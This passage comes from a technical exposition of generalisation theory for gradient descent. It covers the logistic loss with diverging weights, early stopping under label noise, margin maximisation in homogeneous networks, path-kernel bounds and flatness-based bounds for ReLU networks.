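With a polynomial tail, the gradient remains large enough at big margins to keep the weights growing, and the guarantee disappears if training runs for too long. The best stopping time is about $T=n$. For the tail $u^{-2}$, the 2022 paper gives an error rate of $n^{-1/2}$ when training stops at $T=n$, while the best margin guarantee for the limiting direction gives only $n^{-1/3}$.

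The rates are tight in that, for each tail, some loss and distribution nearly attain them. In the construction, an example that appears with probability $1/n$ is often missing from the sample, and the trained weights give it a negative margin proportional to their norm. The loss used there grows quadratically at negative margins, so this example contributes about $B_T^2/n$ to the expected loss. The logistic loss grows only linearly at negative margins, and Schliserman and Koren do not know whether limiting the slope of the loss would allow a better bound. The constants are also far from practical, since the theorem contains a factor known only to be below 100,000.

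All of these proofs use a small step size. With a large one, according to *Large Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression* (2025), the known norm bound is of order $(\eta+\ln(\eta T))/\gamma$, so the step size adds to the radius. Large steps can also make training much faster. *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2026) proves that with $\eta=1/\varepsilon$ the training loss reaches $\varepsilon$ in a number of steps that grows like a power of $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, compared with about $1/\varepsilon$ in the classical theory. The norm bound is then of order $1/(\varepsilon\gamma)$, compared with $\ln(1/\varepsilon)/\gamma$ for small steps.

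### Telgarsky's proof without projection

Shamir's argument requires a distribution with a positive margin. *Stochastic linear optimization never overfits with quadratically-bounded losses on general data* (Telgarsky, 2022) drops this requirement for stochastic gradient descent that uses a fresh example at every step, so the number of examples $n$ equals the number of steps $T$. The algorithm has no projection, penalty or other constraint on the weights, and there may be no finite optimal weights. The proof compares the iterates with a reference vector $w_{\rm ref}$ of finite length that is good but need not be optimal.

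Start from zero and let $\|w_{\rm ref}\|\ge1$. For the logistic loss and a suitable step size of order $1/\sqrt{T\ln(T/\delta)}$, the theorem gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\frac1T\sum_{t<T}F(w_t)\le F(w_{\rm ref})+C\,\|w_{\rm ref}\|^2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(T/\delta)}T}.$$

The expected loss of $w_{\rm ref}$ must be within $\|w_{\rm ref}\|^2/(2\sqrt T)$ of the lowest possible value. A suitable reference always exists, such as the minimiser of the expected loss plus a small penalty on the norm. The norm of this reference takes the place of a norm limit.

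The difficulty in the proof is that concentration inequalities need bounded quantities, and nothing obviously bounds the weights. Telgarsky solves this with an imaginary second run:

1. The second run starts at the same point and sees the same examples in the same order. After each step, it projects its weights $v_t$ onto a ball around $w_{\rm ref}$, whose radius is a constant times $\|w_{\rm ref}\|$.
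2. Since $v_t$ cannot leave the ball, a concentration inequality applies. With high probability, the squared distance $\|v_t-w_{\rm ref}\|^2$ is at most its initial value, plus $2\eta$ times the sum of $F(w_{\rm ref})-F(v_j)$ over earlier steps, plus an error term. For the chosen step size, the total is strictly less than the squared radius.
3. The second run therefore never reaches the edge of the ball, and the projection never changes anything. By induction over the steps, the two runs are identical, so the real weights stay in the ball too.

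Standard proofs only bound the loss, so they drop the squared distance on the left-hand side of step 2. Telgarsky keeps this term because it limits how far the weights can move.

A second theorem gives faster rates, with a constant step size, when some reference vector has a very small expected loss. It covers a case with no margin. Suppose that the inputs lie on a sphere, the label is the sign of the first coordinate, and that coordinate is uniform on $[-1,1]$. A perfect classifier exists, but some inputs lie arbitrarily close to its boundary. The best weight vector of length $r$ has an expected loss of about $\pi^2/(12r)$, so no finite vector is optimal. With a reference vector of length $T^{1/3}$, Telgarsky's bound on the average expected loss is of order $\ln(T/\delta)/T^{1/3}$. If rare examples have a tiny margin and all the others have a large one, the reference vector can be chosen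 without regard to the rare examples, and the bound then depends on the larger margin.

The slower theorem also covers noisy labels, but it allows only a single pass over the data with steps of order $1/\sqrt T$, which is a form of early stopping. Telgarsky extends the method to training that uses the whole sample at every step, though Schliserman and Koren note that this bound holds only for $T\le n$.

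### When confidence counts

The logistic loss, unlike the error rate, depends on the size of the score. If the maximum-margin classifier misclassifies a new example, the loss on that example grows without limit as the weights do. Soudry and colleagues prove that the loss on a validation set (held-out data for monitoring training) grows at least like $\ln t$ if the set contains such an example. For example, if $\gamma=0.1$ and 1% of new examples have a normalised margin of $-0.1$, these examples add about 0.14 to the expected loss at $t=10^6$ and 0.28 at $t=10^{12}$, but they add one percentage point to the error rate at both times.

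Soudry and colleagues observed the same pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR10. Between 50 and 4,000 passes over the data, the norm rose from 13.6 to 27.5. The validation loss more than doubled, from 0.52 to 1.18, but the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. They recommend using the validation error rather than the validation loss to decide when to stop training.

On separable distributions, the growth of the loss is rarely a practical problem. Ignoring constants, Schliserman and Koren's bound $(\ln T)^2/(\gamma^2n)$ reaches 1 only when $\ln T=\gamma\sqrt n$. For $\gamma=0.1$ and $n=1{,}000{,}000$, this takes $e^{100}$ steps.

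### Noisy labels and early stopping

If some labels are wrong at random, no classifier has a positive margin on the whole distribution. The training sample can still be separable when there are at least as many input dimensions as examples, and then the weights still diverge. The margin bound remains valid for the sample's margin, but it is no longer small. The error rate cannot fall below the noise level, so the bound cannot either, which means the sample's margin is at most of order $1/\sqrt n$ up to logarithms.

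Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, study this case with Gaussian inputs of covariance $\Sigma$ and labels drawn from a logistic model,

$$\Pr(y=1\mid x)=\frac1{1+e^{-\langle w^*,x\rangle}} .$$

The vector $w^*$ minimises both the expected loss and the error rate. If $w^*$ has finite norm and gradient descent stops as soon as the training loss is no higher than that of $w^*$, the argument from Shamir's first step shows that the weights just before the stop have norm at most $2\|w^*\|$. On a separable distribution, good comparison vectors exist at every level of training loss, and their norm grows only logarithmically. With noisy labels, the comparison with $w^*$ no longer works once the training loss drops below that of $w^*$, because the weights are then fitting noise.

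For the stopped weights, a Rademacher bound on the ball limits the excess of the expected loss over its minimum to order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\max\{1,\ \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)\,\|w^*\|^2\}}n}$$

up to logarithms. The trace $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the mean squared length of an input, so this is the familiar $BR/\sqrt n$ with $\|w^*\|$ in place of $B$. If $w^*$ has infinite length, Wu and colleagues stop earlier and compare the weights with a truncated version of $w^*$. The excess loss still tends to zero as $n$ grows.

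The diverging run lacks these guarantees. As $T$ goes to infinity on a separable sample, its expected logistic loss becomes infinite. Its predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1 for almost every input, although the true ones do not, so their mean squared error stays above a positive constant. Rescaling the weights afterwards would repair the confidence but not the direction. For a class of problems in which $\Sigma^{1/2}w^*$ has few non-zero entries and the number of dimensions is about $n\ln n$, Wu and colleagues prove that every linear classifier that fits all the training labels has an excess error rate of at least order

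$$\frac1{\sqrt{\ln n}}.$$

Going from a million to a trillion examples lowers this expression only from 0.27 to 0.19. Reaching a given excess error therefore takes exponentially many examples without early stopping, but only polynomially many with it.

Buna, Liu and Rebeschini (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification*, obtain a similar contrast for two Gaussian clusters with randomly flipped labels. They stop gradient descent when the norm of the weights first reaches four times that of the best classifier. If the eigenvalues of the covariance fall like $i^{-2}$, the excess error rate of the stopped weights is of order $n^{-2/3}$, and no method has a better worst-case rate. Classifiers that fit every label have an excess error rate of at least order $1/\ln n$ when the dimension is about $n\ln n$.

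Both stopping rules use $w^*$, which is unknown in practice, so one would have to choose the stopping time with validation data. Weight decay is an alternative to early stopping. Wu and colleagues compare the weights after $T$ steps from zero with the minimiser of the training loss plus $\frac\lambda2\|w\|^2$, where $\lambda=1/(\eta T)$. For any smooth convex loss and a small enough step size, the ratio of the two norms lies between 0.585 and 3.415, and the angle between the two vectors is at most 45 degrees. With $\eta=1$, stopping after 10,000 steps roughly corresponds to $\lambda=0.0001$.

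Early stopping is not always necessary when labels are noisy. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, analyse kernel methods trained with the squared loss when a fixed share of the labels is random. For some kernels the test error rises late in training, and for others it falls until the fit is perfect. The outcome depends on the balance between the linear part of the kernel, which learns the true rule, and the higher-order part, which lets it fit the random labels. The squared loss has a finite minimiser, so these results do not cover weights that diverge. However, in image experiments with 20% random labels, large convolutional networks reached their lowest test error only after fitting all of those labels. The same happened with the cross-entropy loss, the multi-class form of the logistic loss.

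## Deep networks whose weights grow without limit

Under the logistic loss, the weights of a deep network can diverge just as those of a linear classifier do, and depth makes the output grow faster than the weights. Write $w$ for all the weights of a network together and $\|w\|$ for the length of this vector. A network is homogeneous of order $L$ if

$$f(cw,x)=c^Lf(w,x)\qquad\text{for every } c>0.$$

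If a ReLU network has depth $L$ and no biases, multiplying all its weights by $c > 0$ multiplies its output by $c^L$, because each layer contributes a factor of $c$. For example, doubling all the weights of a five-layer network multiplies its scores by 32 and leaves every predicted label unchanged.

### The normalised margin in place of a norm limit

Dividing the weights by their length therefore gives a network that assigns the same labels. Its smallest training margin is the normalised margin of the original network,

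$$\hat\gamma(w)=\min_i\frac{y_if(w,x_i)}{\|w\|^L}.$$

After this rescaling, a diverging trajectory becomes a path on the unit sphere. The sphere lies inside a ball that we can fix before seeing the data, so a fixed-ball bound applies at every step of training. The bound gets worse only if $\hat\gamma$ shrinks.

For a two-layer network $\sum_ja_j[\langle w_j,x\rangle]_+$, the path norm is at most half the sum of squared weights, $\frac12\|w\|^2$, so the rescaled network has path norm at most $1/2$. By the complexity bound for the path norm, the class of all such networks has Rademacher complexity at most $R/\sqrt n$ at any width. Training determines the margin, so we also need a union over the levels $\gamma=R/2,\,R/4,\,R/8$ and so on, which at most doubles the main term. If $\hat\gamma(w)>0$, the error rate on new data is then at most

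$$\frac{4R}{\hat\gamma(w)\sqrt n}$$

plus a term of order $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/n}$ and a doubly logarithmic term in $1/\hat\gamma$. Since $\hat\gamma$ cannot exceed $R/2$, the main term is at least 0.08 for $n=10{,}000$.

Using the squared norm instead of the path norm makes little difference after long training. Under gradient flow, $a_j^2-\|w_j\|^2$ stays constant for every hidden unit, because scaling $a_j$ has the same effect on the output as scaling $w_j$. The difference between $\|w\|^2$ and twice the path norm is $\sum_j(|a_j|-\|w_j\|)^2$, which is at most $\sum_j\big|a_j^2-\|w_j\|^2\big|$. This bound is constant while both quantities go to infinity, so their ratio tends to 1.

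For a fully connected network of depth $L$, the product of the layers' Frobenius norms is at most $\|w\|^L/L^{L/2}$, so the bound of Golowich and colleagues has a main term of order $\sqrt L\,L^{-L/2}R/(\hat\gamma\sqrt n)$. The factor $L^{-L/2}$ helps less than it appears to, because $\hat\gamma$ is at most $L^{-L/2}R$.

### Why the margin does not collapse

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved that a slightly smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases late in training. Their theorem assumes a homogeneous network, a loss with an exponential tail, and a time $t_0$ at which the loss is already small. For the exponential loss, let $q_i=y_if(w,x_i)$ be the margin of example $i$ and $E=\sum_ie^{-q_i}$ the total training loss. The condition is $E<1$ at time $t_0$, which implies that every training label is right. The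 smoothed margin is

$$\tilde\gamma(w)=\frac{\ln(1/E)}{\|w\|^L},$$

and it lies below $\hat\gamma(w)$ by at most $\ln n/\|w\|^L$.

The proof for gradient flow on $E$ takes three steps. Write $r=\|w\|$, with a dot for the derivative in time.

1. Differentiating $f(cw,x)=c^Lf(w,x)$ at $c=1$ gives $\langle\nabla q_i,w\rangle=Lq_i$. Every margin is at least $\ln(1/E)$, because no single loss exceeds the total. Hence
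$$r\dot r=\langle w,\dot w\rangle=L\sum_ie^{-q_i}q_i\ge L\,E\ln(1/E).$$
2. The loss falls at the rate $\|\dot w\|^2$, which is at least $\dot r^2$, the part of the motion that points away from the origin.
3. Dividing one by the other,
$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\ln\frac1E=\frac{-\dot E}{E\ln(1/E)}\ge\frac{L\dot r^2}{r\dot r}=\frac{d}{dt}\ln r^L .$$

The numerator of $\tilde\gamma$ therefore grows at least as fast as the denominator in relative terms. Motion perpendicular to the weight vector adds to $\|\dot w\|^2$ but not to $\dot r^2$, so $\tilde\gamma$ strictly increases whenever the direction of the weights changes.

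A generalisation bound calculated at one moment can therefore cover the rest of the training run. Suppose $n=100{,}000$, $R=1$, every training margin of a two-layer network is 20, and $\|w\|^2=100$. Then the normalised margin $\hat\gamma$ is 0.2 and the main term of the bound is 0.06. The smoothed margin $\tilde\gamma$ is 0.085. The normalised margin can never fall below that value from then on, so the main term stays below 0.15 however long gradient flow continues. But at the threshold $E=1$, $\tilde\gamma$ is zero, so the guarantee becomes useful only once the loss is well below 1.

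The threshold is also strict. For the logistic loss, a total of $\ln2$ is enough, which averages 0.000014 per image for 50,000 images. The networks that Neyshabur, Li and colleagues trained to a loss of 0.01 were still far above that average.

Lyu and Li also found the speed of the divergence. The training loss is of order $1/(t(\ln t)^{2-2/L})$ and the weight norm of order $(\ln t)^{1/L}$, which for $L=1$ are the rates of the linear case. Any direction to which the weights converge solves, after rescaling, the first-order conditions of the margin problem

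$$\min_w\tfrac12\|w\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_if(w,x_i)\ge1\ \text{ for all } i .$$

These Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions require that $w=\sum_i\lambda_i\nabla q_i(w)$ with $\lambda_i\ge0$, and that $\lambda_i=0$ for every example whose margin is above 1. Solving the problem exactly would give the largest possible normalised margin. Ji and Telgarsky later proved that, under gradient flow, the direction does converge for homogeneous ReLU networks.

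The results for gradient flow cover ReLU networks. For gradient descent with finite step sizes, Lyu and Li assume that the network is twice differentiable away from zero, which excludes ReLU networks.

### Infinitely wide two-layer networks

A KKT point satisfies only a local condition, so it may not have the largest margin. For infinitely wide two-layer networks, however, Chizat and Bach (2020) showed in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks* that the limit does attain the largest margin.

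Each hidden unit, with its input and output weights combined into one vector $v$, contributes $\|v\|^2$ times the output of a unit of length 1 in the same direction. We can therefore describe a network by the total squared norm of its units in each direction. The output is linear in these totals, so the margin problem becomes convex. Its solution has the largest margin among all functions of variation norm at most 1 (this variation norm agrees with the earlier one up to a factor of 2).

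Gradient flow acts on the weights rather than on the amounts, so convexity alone does not guarantee that training solves the problem. But a unit's length grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to how much adding weight in its direction would improve a smoothed margin. If an unused direction were better than those the network relies on, any unit there would eventually overtake the others. The theorem therefore assumes that the initial units cover every direction. It also assumes that the distribution of squared norm over directions and the relative influence of the training examples both converge. Chizat and Bach leave both convergence questions open.

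The theorem fully covers squared ReLU units. Ordinary ReLU units have only a partial version, under an assumption that Chizat and Bach consider too strong. Neither version gives a rate or the width that a finite network needs.

Knowing which function training selects makes it possible to bound the margin from the data alone. Suppose that, after projection onto some $r$-dimensional subspace, points of opposite classes are still at least $\Delta$ apart. Chizat and Bach's bound on the error rate is then roughly of order

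$$\frac{C(r)}{\sqrt n}\Big(\frac R\Delta\Big)^{(r+3)/2}.$$

The projection does not have to be known in advance. If only the output layer is trained, the limit is a kernel classifier, and the same bound holds only with $r=d$. When $R/\Delta=10$, the power of $R/\Delta$ in the bound is about 316 at $r=2$ and a billion at $r=15$. The theorem does not specify $C(r)$, so we cannot compute the bound for a particular data set.

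In experiments with 1,000 hidden ReLU units, where the classes depended on two input coordinates and the others were noise, training both layers gave a lower test error than training only the output layer. In another run, with initial weights of standard deviation 40, the classifier first approached the tangent kernel solution and only later the classifier with the largest margin in variation norm.

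### A limit with the wrong margin

At finite width, training can miss the largest margin by any factor. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, give an example with two hidden ReLU units and two training points,

$$x_1=(1,\tfrac14),\qquad x_2=(-1,\tfrac14),$$

both with label 1. Suppose that the first unit starts out active on both points, with a positive output weight, and the second on neither. The second unit then has zero gradient and never moves. The first has to serve both points, so its weight vector turns towards $(0,1)$, where the inputs are small. The limit, scaled to margin 1, has input weights $(0,2)$ and output weight 2, for a squared norm of 8.

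Giving each point its own unit would need a squared norm of only about 3.9. The normalised margin in the limit is therefore less than half of the best one. If we replace $\frac14$ by 0.01, the ratio becomes 50. The limit is not even a local optimum, because a small change that brings in the second unit lowers the norm while keeping both margins at 1. Standard random initialisation produces such a start with constant probability. In a very wide network, some unit will almost surely point towards each example, as Chizat and Bach's assumption about the initial directions guarantees.

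The limit can also fail to be a local optimum when every unit has non-zero weights, as in another example of Vardi and colleagues with four hidden units. If every hidden unit of a two-layer network without shared weights receives a non-zero input on every example, the limit must be a local optimum, but it may not be a global one. Fully connected networks without activations reach the global optimum at any depth.

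The margin bound still applies, because it uses the network's actual margin, which can be computed after training whether or not it is the largest possible. Lyu and Li's monotonicity result also still holds, since it does not depend on where the path ends. But the margin can no longer be predicted from the data, and the linear theory relied on that prediction to give a guarantee before training. In the example above, the data allow a main term 2 or 50 times smaller than the one that training obtains.

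### How long the limit takes

The late phase is also very slow. In a five-layer network, the norm grows like $(\ln t)^{1/5}$, so going from a thousand to a trillion steps increases it by about a third. The smoothed and normalised margins can differ by $\ln n/\|w\|^L$. With $n=50{,}000$, the training margins may have to exceed 108 to guarantee that the two agree within 10%, which would take more than $10^{40}$ steps at a constant step size.

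Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST for 10,000 passes over the data. With a constant learning rate, the normalised margin kept growing but reached only about 0.00018. A schedule that increased the learning rate as the loss fell brought it to about 0.0012. By then the training loss was below $10^{-800}$, too small for double-precision arithmetic to represent. Longer training also increased the distance from both training and test images to the decision boundary.

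Lyu and Li do have a finite-time result, which shows that the path passes close to a KKT point after a certain amount of training. Chizat and Bach obtain a rate when the directions of the hidden units are fixed and training changes only their lengths. If the steps follow the gradient of the logarithm of the loss and shrink like $1/\sqrt t$, the best margin reached so far is within order $(\ln t)/\sqrt t$ of the largest margin possible with those directions. However, fixing the directions prevents feature learning, so a network may need far more units.

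### Biases, skip connections and large steps

Most networks in use are not exactly homogeneous. In $f(x)=a[\langle v,x\rangle]_++b$, scaling all the weights by $c$ multiplies the first term by $c^2$ but the output bias $b$ only by $c$. A skip connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, also produces terms that scale with different powers of $c$.

Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, extend the theory to networks in which the mismatch is of lower order than the output. They require that

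$$\big|\langle\nabla_wf(w,x),w\rangle-Lf(w,x)\big|\le p'(\|w\|)$$

for a polynomial $p$ of degree at most $L$ with non-negative coefficients, together with similar growth limits on $f$ and its gradient. In the example with the output bias, $L=2$ and the left-hand side is $|b|$, so $p'(r)=r$ will do.

The training loss must now be small enough to outweigh the mismatch. From $p$, Cai and colleagues compute a second polynomial $p_a$, of degree at most $L-1$, and assume that at some time $F_S(w)<e^{-p_a(\|w\|)}/n$. In the example $p_a(r)=r$. With $n=10{,}000$ and $\|w\|=10$, the average loss has to be below $4.5\times10^{-9}$, compared with $10^{-4}$ for a homogeneous network. From then on, under gradient flow, the modified margin

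$$\frac{\ln(1/(nF_S(w)))-p_a(\|w\|)}{\|w\|^L}$$

increases, the loss and the norm follow Lyu and Li's rates, and the direction of the weights converges. If the network is also continuously differentiable with a regular enough gradient, the limit satisfies the KKT conditions for $\lim_{r\to\infty}f(rw,x)/r^L$, the homogeneous network that remains when all the weights are very large. In the example, this network is $a[\langle v,x\rangle]_+$, without the output bias.

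The condition on the architecture holds for residual networks without batch normalisation and common smooth activations such as GELU. It fails for normalisation layers and the softmax function, because their outputs are bounded. It therefore also fails for standard transformers, whose attention layers contain a softmax. Any nearly homogeneous network whose homogeneous limit can separate the data has some weights that meet the loss condition, but Cai and colleagues prove that training reaches such weights in just one case, a small two-layer network on symmetric data.

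Their result also covers gradient descent with any fixed step size $\eta$, provided the network is twice differentiable and the loss has fallen below a level proportional to $1/\eta$. *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Two-Layer Networks* (2024) had proved the case of order 1, where the margin improves once training enters a stable phase. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) points out that ReLU networks do not meet this theory's smoothness assumptions, and studies such networks on three points that no linear classifier can separate.

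Other optimisers lead to different margin-maximisation problems. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) derives KKT conditions in which a different norm can replace the Euclidean one. *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) does the same for mirror flow, a variant of gradient flow that measures the weights with a potential function. A margin that is large relative to another norm need not be large relative to $\|w\|$. The Euclidean norm of $P$ weights can be $\sqrt P$ times the largest single weight, and the normalised margin divides by the $L$-th power of the norm, so changing the norm can change the margin by a factor of $P^{L/2}$. A generalisation bound for such a network would have to use the norm that its optimiser favours or measure the Euclidean margin directly.

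### Adding up gradients along the path

A different approach does not ask where the weights are heading and bounds the gap through the path they have taken. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel*, start from the chain rule. Let $z=(x,y)$ be any example and $\ell(w,z)$ its loss. Under gradient flow on $F_S$, this loss changes at the rate $-\frac1n\sum_i\langle\nabla\ell(w,z),\nabla\ell(w,z_i)\rangle$. Integrating over the training time gives

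$$\ell(w(T),z)=\ell(w(0),z)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nK_T(z,z_i),\qquad K_T(z,z')=\int_0^T\langle\nabla\ell(w(t),z),\nabla\ell(w(t),z')\rangle\,dt .$$

The loss path kernel $K_T$ is large for two examples if the same changes to the weights lowered the loss on both. Unlike the neural tangent kernel at initialisation, it reflects how the features change during training.

The trained loss is thus a linear function of the features that belong to $K_T$, plus a term fixed before training. The squared length of its coefficient vector is

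$$\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i,j}K_T(z_i,z_j)=\int_0^T\|\nabla F_S(w(t))\|^2dt=F_S(w(0))-F_S(w(T)).$$

For a loss between 0 and 1, this is at most 1 however far the weights travel. The drop in training loss therefore does the work of a norm limit. Inserting it into the Rademacher bound for linear predictors gives the main term

$$\Gamma=\frac2{\sqrt n}\,\sqrt{F_S(w(0))-F_S(w(T))}\,\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\int_0^T\|\nabla\ell(w(t),z_i)\|^2dt\right)^{1/2}.$$

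With probability at least $1-\delta$, the generalisation gap is at most $\Gamma+\varepsilon+3\sqrt{\ln(4n/\delta)/(2n)}$. The term $\varepsilon$ appears because the kernel depends on the training sample, so the hypothesis class has to include the kernels that other samples would have produced. Chen and colleagues use a stability argument to show that these kernels are similar.

The proof puts no explicit limit on the weights, but the theorem assumes that the loss lies in $[0,1]$, and that when the weights move a distance of 1, the loss changes by at most $G$ and its gradient by at most $\beta$. For a network with two or more layers, no finite $G$ covers all weights. In the network $a[vx]_+$ with scalar weights, a small change in $v$ can change the output by an amount proportional to $a$, which can be arbitrarily large. Capping the loss does not help, because the problem arises even when the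 output is close to zero. The constants are finite on any bounded region of weights, so for ordinary networks the smoothness assumption implicitly limits the weights.

### What happens to the path bound in a long run

With $G$ and $\beta$ constant, $\varepsilon$ for a non-convex loss is at most of order $\sqrt{T/n}$, and smaller for short runs. It is of order $n^{-1/2}$ up to logarithms when $T$ grows like $\ln\sqrt n$, and $n^{-1/4}$ when $T$ grows like $\sqrt n$. By $T=n$, $\varepsilon$ no longer shrinks with the sample size, and the guarantee is lost. If the training loss falls exponentially, it reaches $1/\sqrt n$ in time of order $\ln\sqrt n$. On a diverging trajectory the training loss falls only about like $1/T$, so reaching $1/\sqrt n$ takes time about $\sqrt n$.

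The main term can behave much better, staying bounded even as the weights diverge. In the linear example with one training point and one weight, the integral of the squared gradient equals the drop in the loss, which never exceeds $\ln2$. In a homogeneous network, Lyu and Li's rates imply that each example's gradient is at most of order $1/(t(\ln t)^{1-1/L})$ late in training. The integral of its square therefore converges, and $\Gamma$ stays bounded for a fixed sample.

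The growth of $\varepsilon$ comes from the stability argument, which allows every gradient to have length $G$ throughout training. For linear classifiers, Schliserman and Koren replaced $G$ with the shrinking loss and kept the dependence on $T$ logarithmic, but their proof also relied on convexity. Without convexity, the distance between two runs that differ in one example can grow exponentially, and Chen and colleagues' estimate of it is proportional to $(e^{\beta T}-1)/n$.

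The experiments measured only $\Gamma$, not the full bound. In one, a two-layer network with 400 hidden units and a smoothed ReLU learned to distinguish cats from dogs on 4,000 CIFAR10 images, using full-batch gradient descent with the logistic loss. Training took 8,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, so $T=80$. Both $\Gamma$ and the measured gap rose and then levelled off. The bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky was 12,557 for the same trained network. The comparison favours $\Gamma$ because it leaves out $\varepsilon$, in which the factor $\sqrt{T/n}$ is already 0.14 before it is multiplied by the constant.

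When Chen and colleagues replaced some of the labels with random ones, $\Gamma$ and the gap both increased, because noisy labels keep the gradients large for longer. $\Gamma$ also tracked the gap in residual networks trained by stochastic gradient descent on all of CIFAR10, including during a late phase of overfitting. The theorem for stochastic training has a larger remainder, of order $T/\sqrt n$ up to logarithms, and does not cover momentum or Adam. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) extends the path-kernel formula for a network's expected output to momentum and Adam, but a formula for the output does not by itself bound the gap.

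## Flatness in place of a norm limit

The path-kernel bound depends on the whole training run, but its smoothness constants still limit the weights of an ordinary network. Another approach considers only where gradient descent can settle. With a fixed step size, gradient descent cannot settle where the training loss curves too sharply. This restriction defines a class of networks without limiting the size of their weights.

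### Where gradient descent can settle

Let $w^*$ be a minimum of the training loss and $H$ the Hessian there, the matrix of second derivatives. Near $w^*$ the gradient is approximately $H(w-w^*)$, so one step of gradient descent gives

$$w_{t+1}-w^*=(I-\eta H)(w_t-w^*).$$

Along an eigenvector of $H$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, each step multiplies the displacement from the minimum by $1-\eta\lambda$. With $\eta=0.1$, this factor is $-0.5$ at $\lambda=15$ and $-1.5$ at $\lambda=25$. At $\lambda=25$, each step moves the weights across the minimum to a point further away. Gradient descent can therefore stay near $w^*$ only if the largest eigenvalue is at most $2/\eta$.

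Trained networks often operate close to this limit. The largest eigenvalue, called the curvature below, tends to rise early in training until it reaches about $2/\eta$, and then hovers there. This is known as the edge of stability. The theory covers every $w$ in the stable class

$$\{w:\ \lambda_{\max}(\nabla^2F_S(w))\le2/\eta\},$$

whether or not $w$ is a minimum. The class depends on the training data, and it is unbounded. For example, a hidden unit that is inactive on every training example has no effect on the training loss or its derivatives, so its weights can be as large as we like.

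### One input variable and the squared loss

Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, proved that flatness can nevertheless prevent overfitting. They study two-layer networks with one input variable,

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^m a_j[w_jx+b_j]_++\beta,$$

and take half the mean squared error as the training loss. Its Hessian is

$$\nabla^2F_S=\frac1n\sum_i\nabla f(x_i)\nabla f(x_i)^\top+\frac1n\sum_i(f(x_i)-y_i)\nabla^2f(x_i),$$

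where the derivatives of $f$ are with respect to the weights. The proof bounds the two sums separately:

1. The largest eigenvalue of the first sum is at least the squared length of the average gradient. The output bias $\beta$ contributes 1 to this squared length.
2. Suppose that unit $j$ has its kink at $t$ and is active on a share $p$ of the examples. The average derivative with respect to $a_j$ is $p|w_j|$ times the mean distance of the active examples from $t$. The derivatives with respect to $w_j$ and $b_j$ together have average length $p|a_j|\sqrt{1+\bar x^2}$, where $\bar x$ is the mean of the active examples.
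3. The sum of two squares is at least twice the product of the two numbers, so unit $j$ contributes at least $2|a_j||w_j|\,g(t_j)$. Here $g(t)$ is $p^2$ times the mean distance times $\sqrt{1+\bar x^2}$, calculated for whichever side of $t$ gives the smaller value.
4. If no input exceeds $x_{\max}\ge1$ in size, the second sum changes the result by at most $2x_{\max}\sqrt{2F_S(w)}$, whatever the weights.

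For every network in the stable class, it follows that

$$\sum_j|a_j||w_j|\,g(t_j)\le\frac1\eta-\frac12+x_{\max}\sqrt{2F_S(w)}.$$

The left-hand side is a path norm in which the data determine how much each unit counts. It is at least $\int|f''(x)|g(x)\,dx$, the total change of slope weighted by $g$. Qiao and colleagues state their theorem for this integral. Mulayoff and colleagues had already proved the case where the network fits every label exactly.

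Rescaling a unit does not change $|a_j||w_j|$, but it can make the curvature arbitrarily large. A sharp network may therefore compute the same function as a flat one. To remove this ambiguity, Yi, Meng and colleagues (2019), in *Positively Scale-Invariant Flatness of ReLU Neural Networks*, proposed measuring flatness in terms of products of weights along paths. The theorem above does not need this change, because no rescaling can bring the curvature below the lower bound in step 3.

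If the inputs are uniform on $[-1,1]$, $g$ is about 0.14 at the centre and 0.00017 at $t=0.9$. With $\eta=0.4$ and a training loss of 0.125, the right-hand side of the bound is 2.5. The bound therefore limits the change in slope at a kink to 18 at the centre, but allows a change of more than 14,000 at $t=0.9$. Flatness controls the function well near the centre of the data but hardly at all near the edges.

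### Why flat networks cannot fit noise

Suppose the inputs are evenly spaced and the labels are pure Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. A function that passes through every label has a total change of slope that grows like $\sigma n^2$, just as it grows like $n^2$ for random labels $\pm1$. Qiao and colleagues prove that weighting by $g$ does not change this order. Every network that fits the noise therefore has a curvature of at least order $\sigma n^2$, at any width, and gradient descent can settle there only if $\eta$ is of order $1/(\sigma n^2)$ or smaller. With $n=1{,}000$ and $\sigma=1$, this is a step size of about one millionth.

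On an interval where $g$ stays above a positive constant, the unweighted change of slope is bounded too. With outputs in a fixed range, the functions in question have a log covering number of order $r^{-1/2}$ at distance $r$. The generalisation gap on the interval is then at most of order $r+r^{-1/4}n^{-1/2}$ up to logarithms, and $r=n^{-2/5}$ gives

$$n^{-2/5}.$$

For uniform inputs, the interval can be the middle two thirds of the range. Strictly speaking, $n$ should be the number of examples inside that interval. The bound holds for networks of any width.

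In regression with noisy labels, the network's mean squared distance from the true function on the interval is of order $n^{-4/5}$, up to logarithmic factors. This is the minimax rate for functions with a bounded total change of slope, and kernel methods have a slower worst-case rate. The result requires the network to fit the labels on the interval at least as well as the true function does, which Qiao and colleagues check only in experiments. They also assume that no single weight exceeds some constant, although this constant does not appear in the stated rate.

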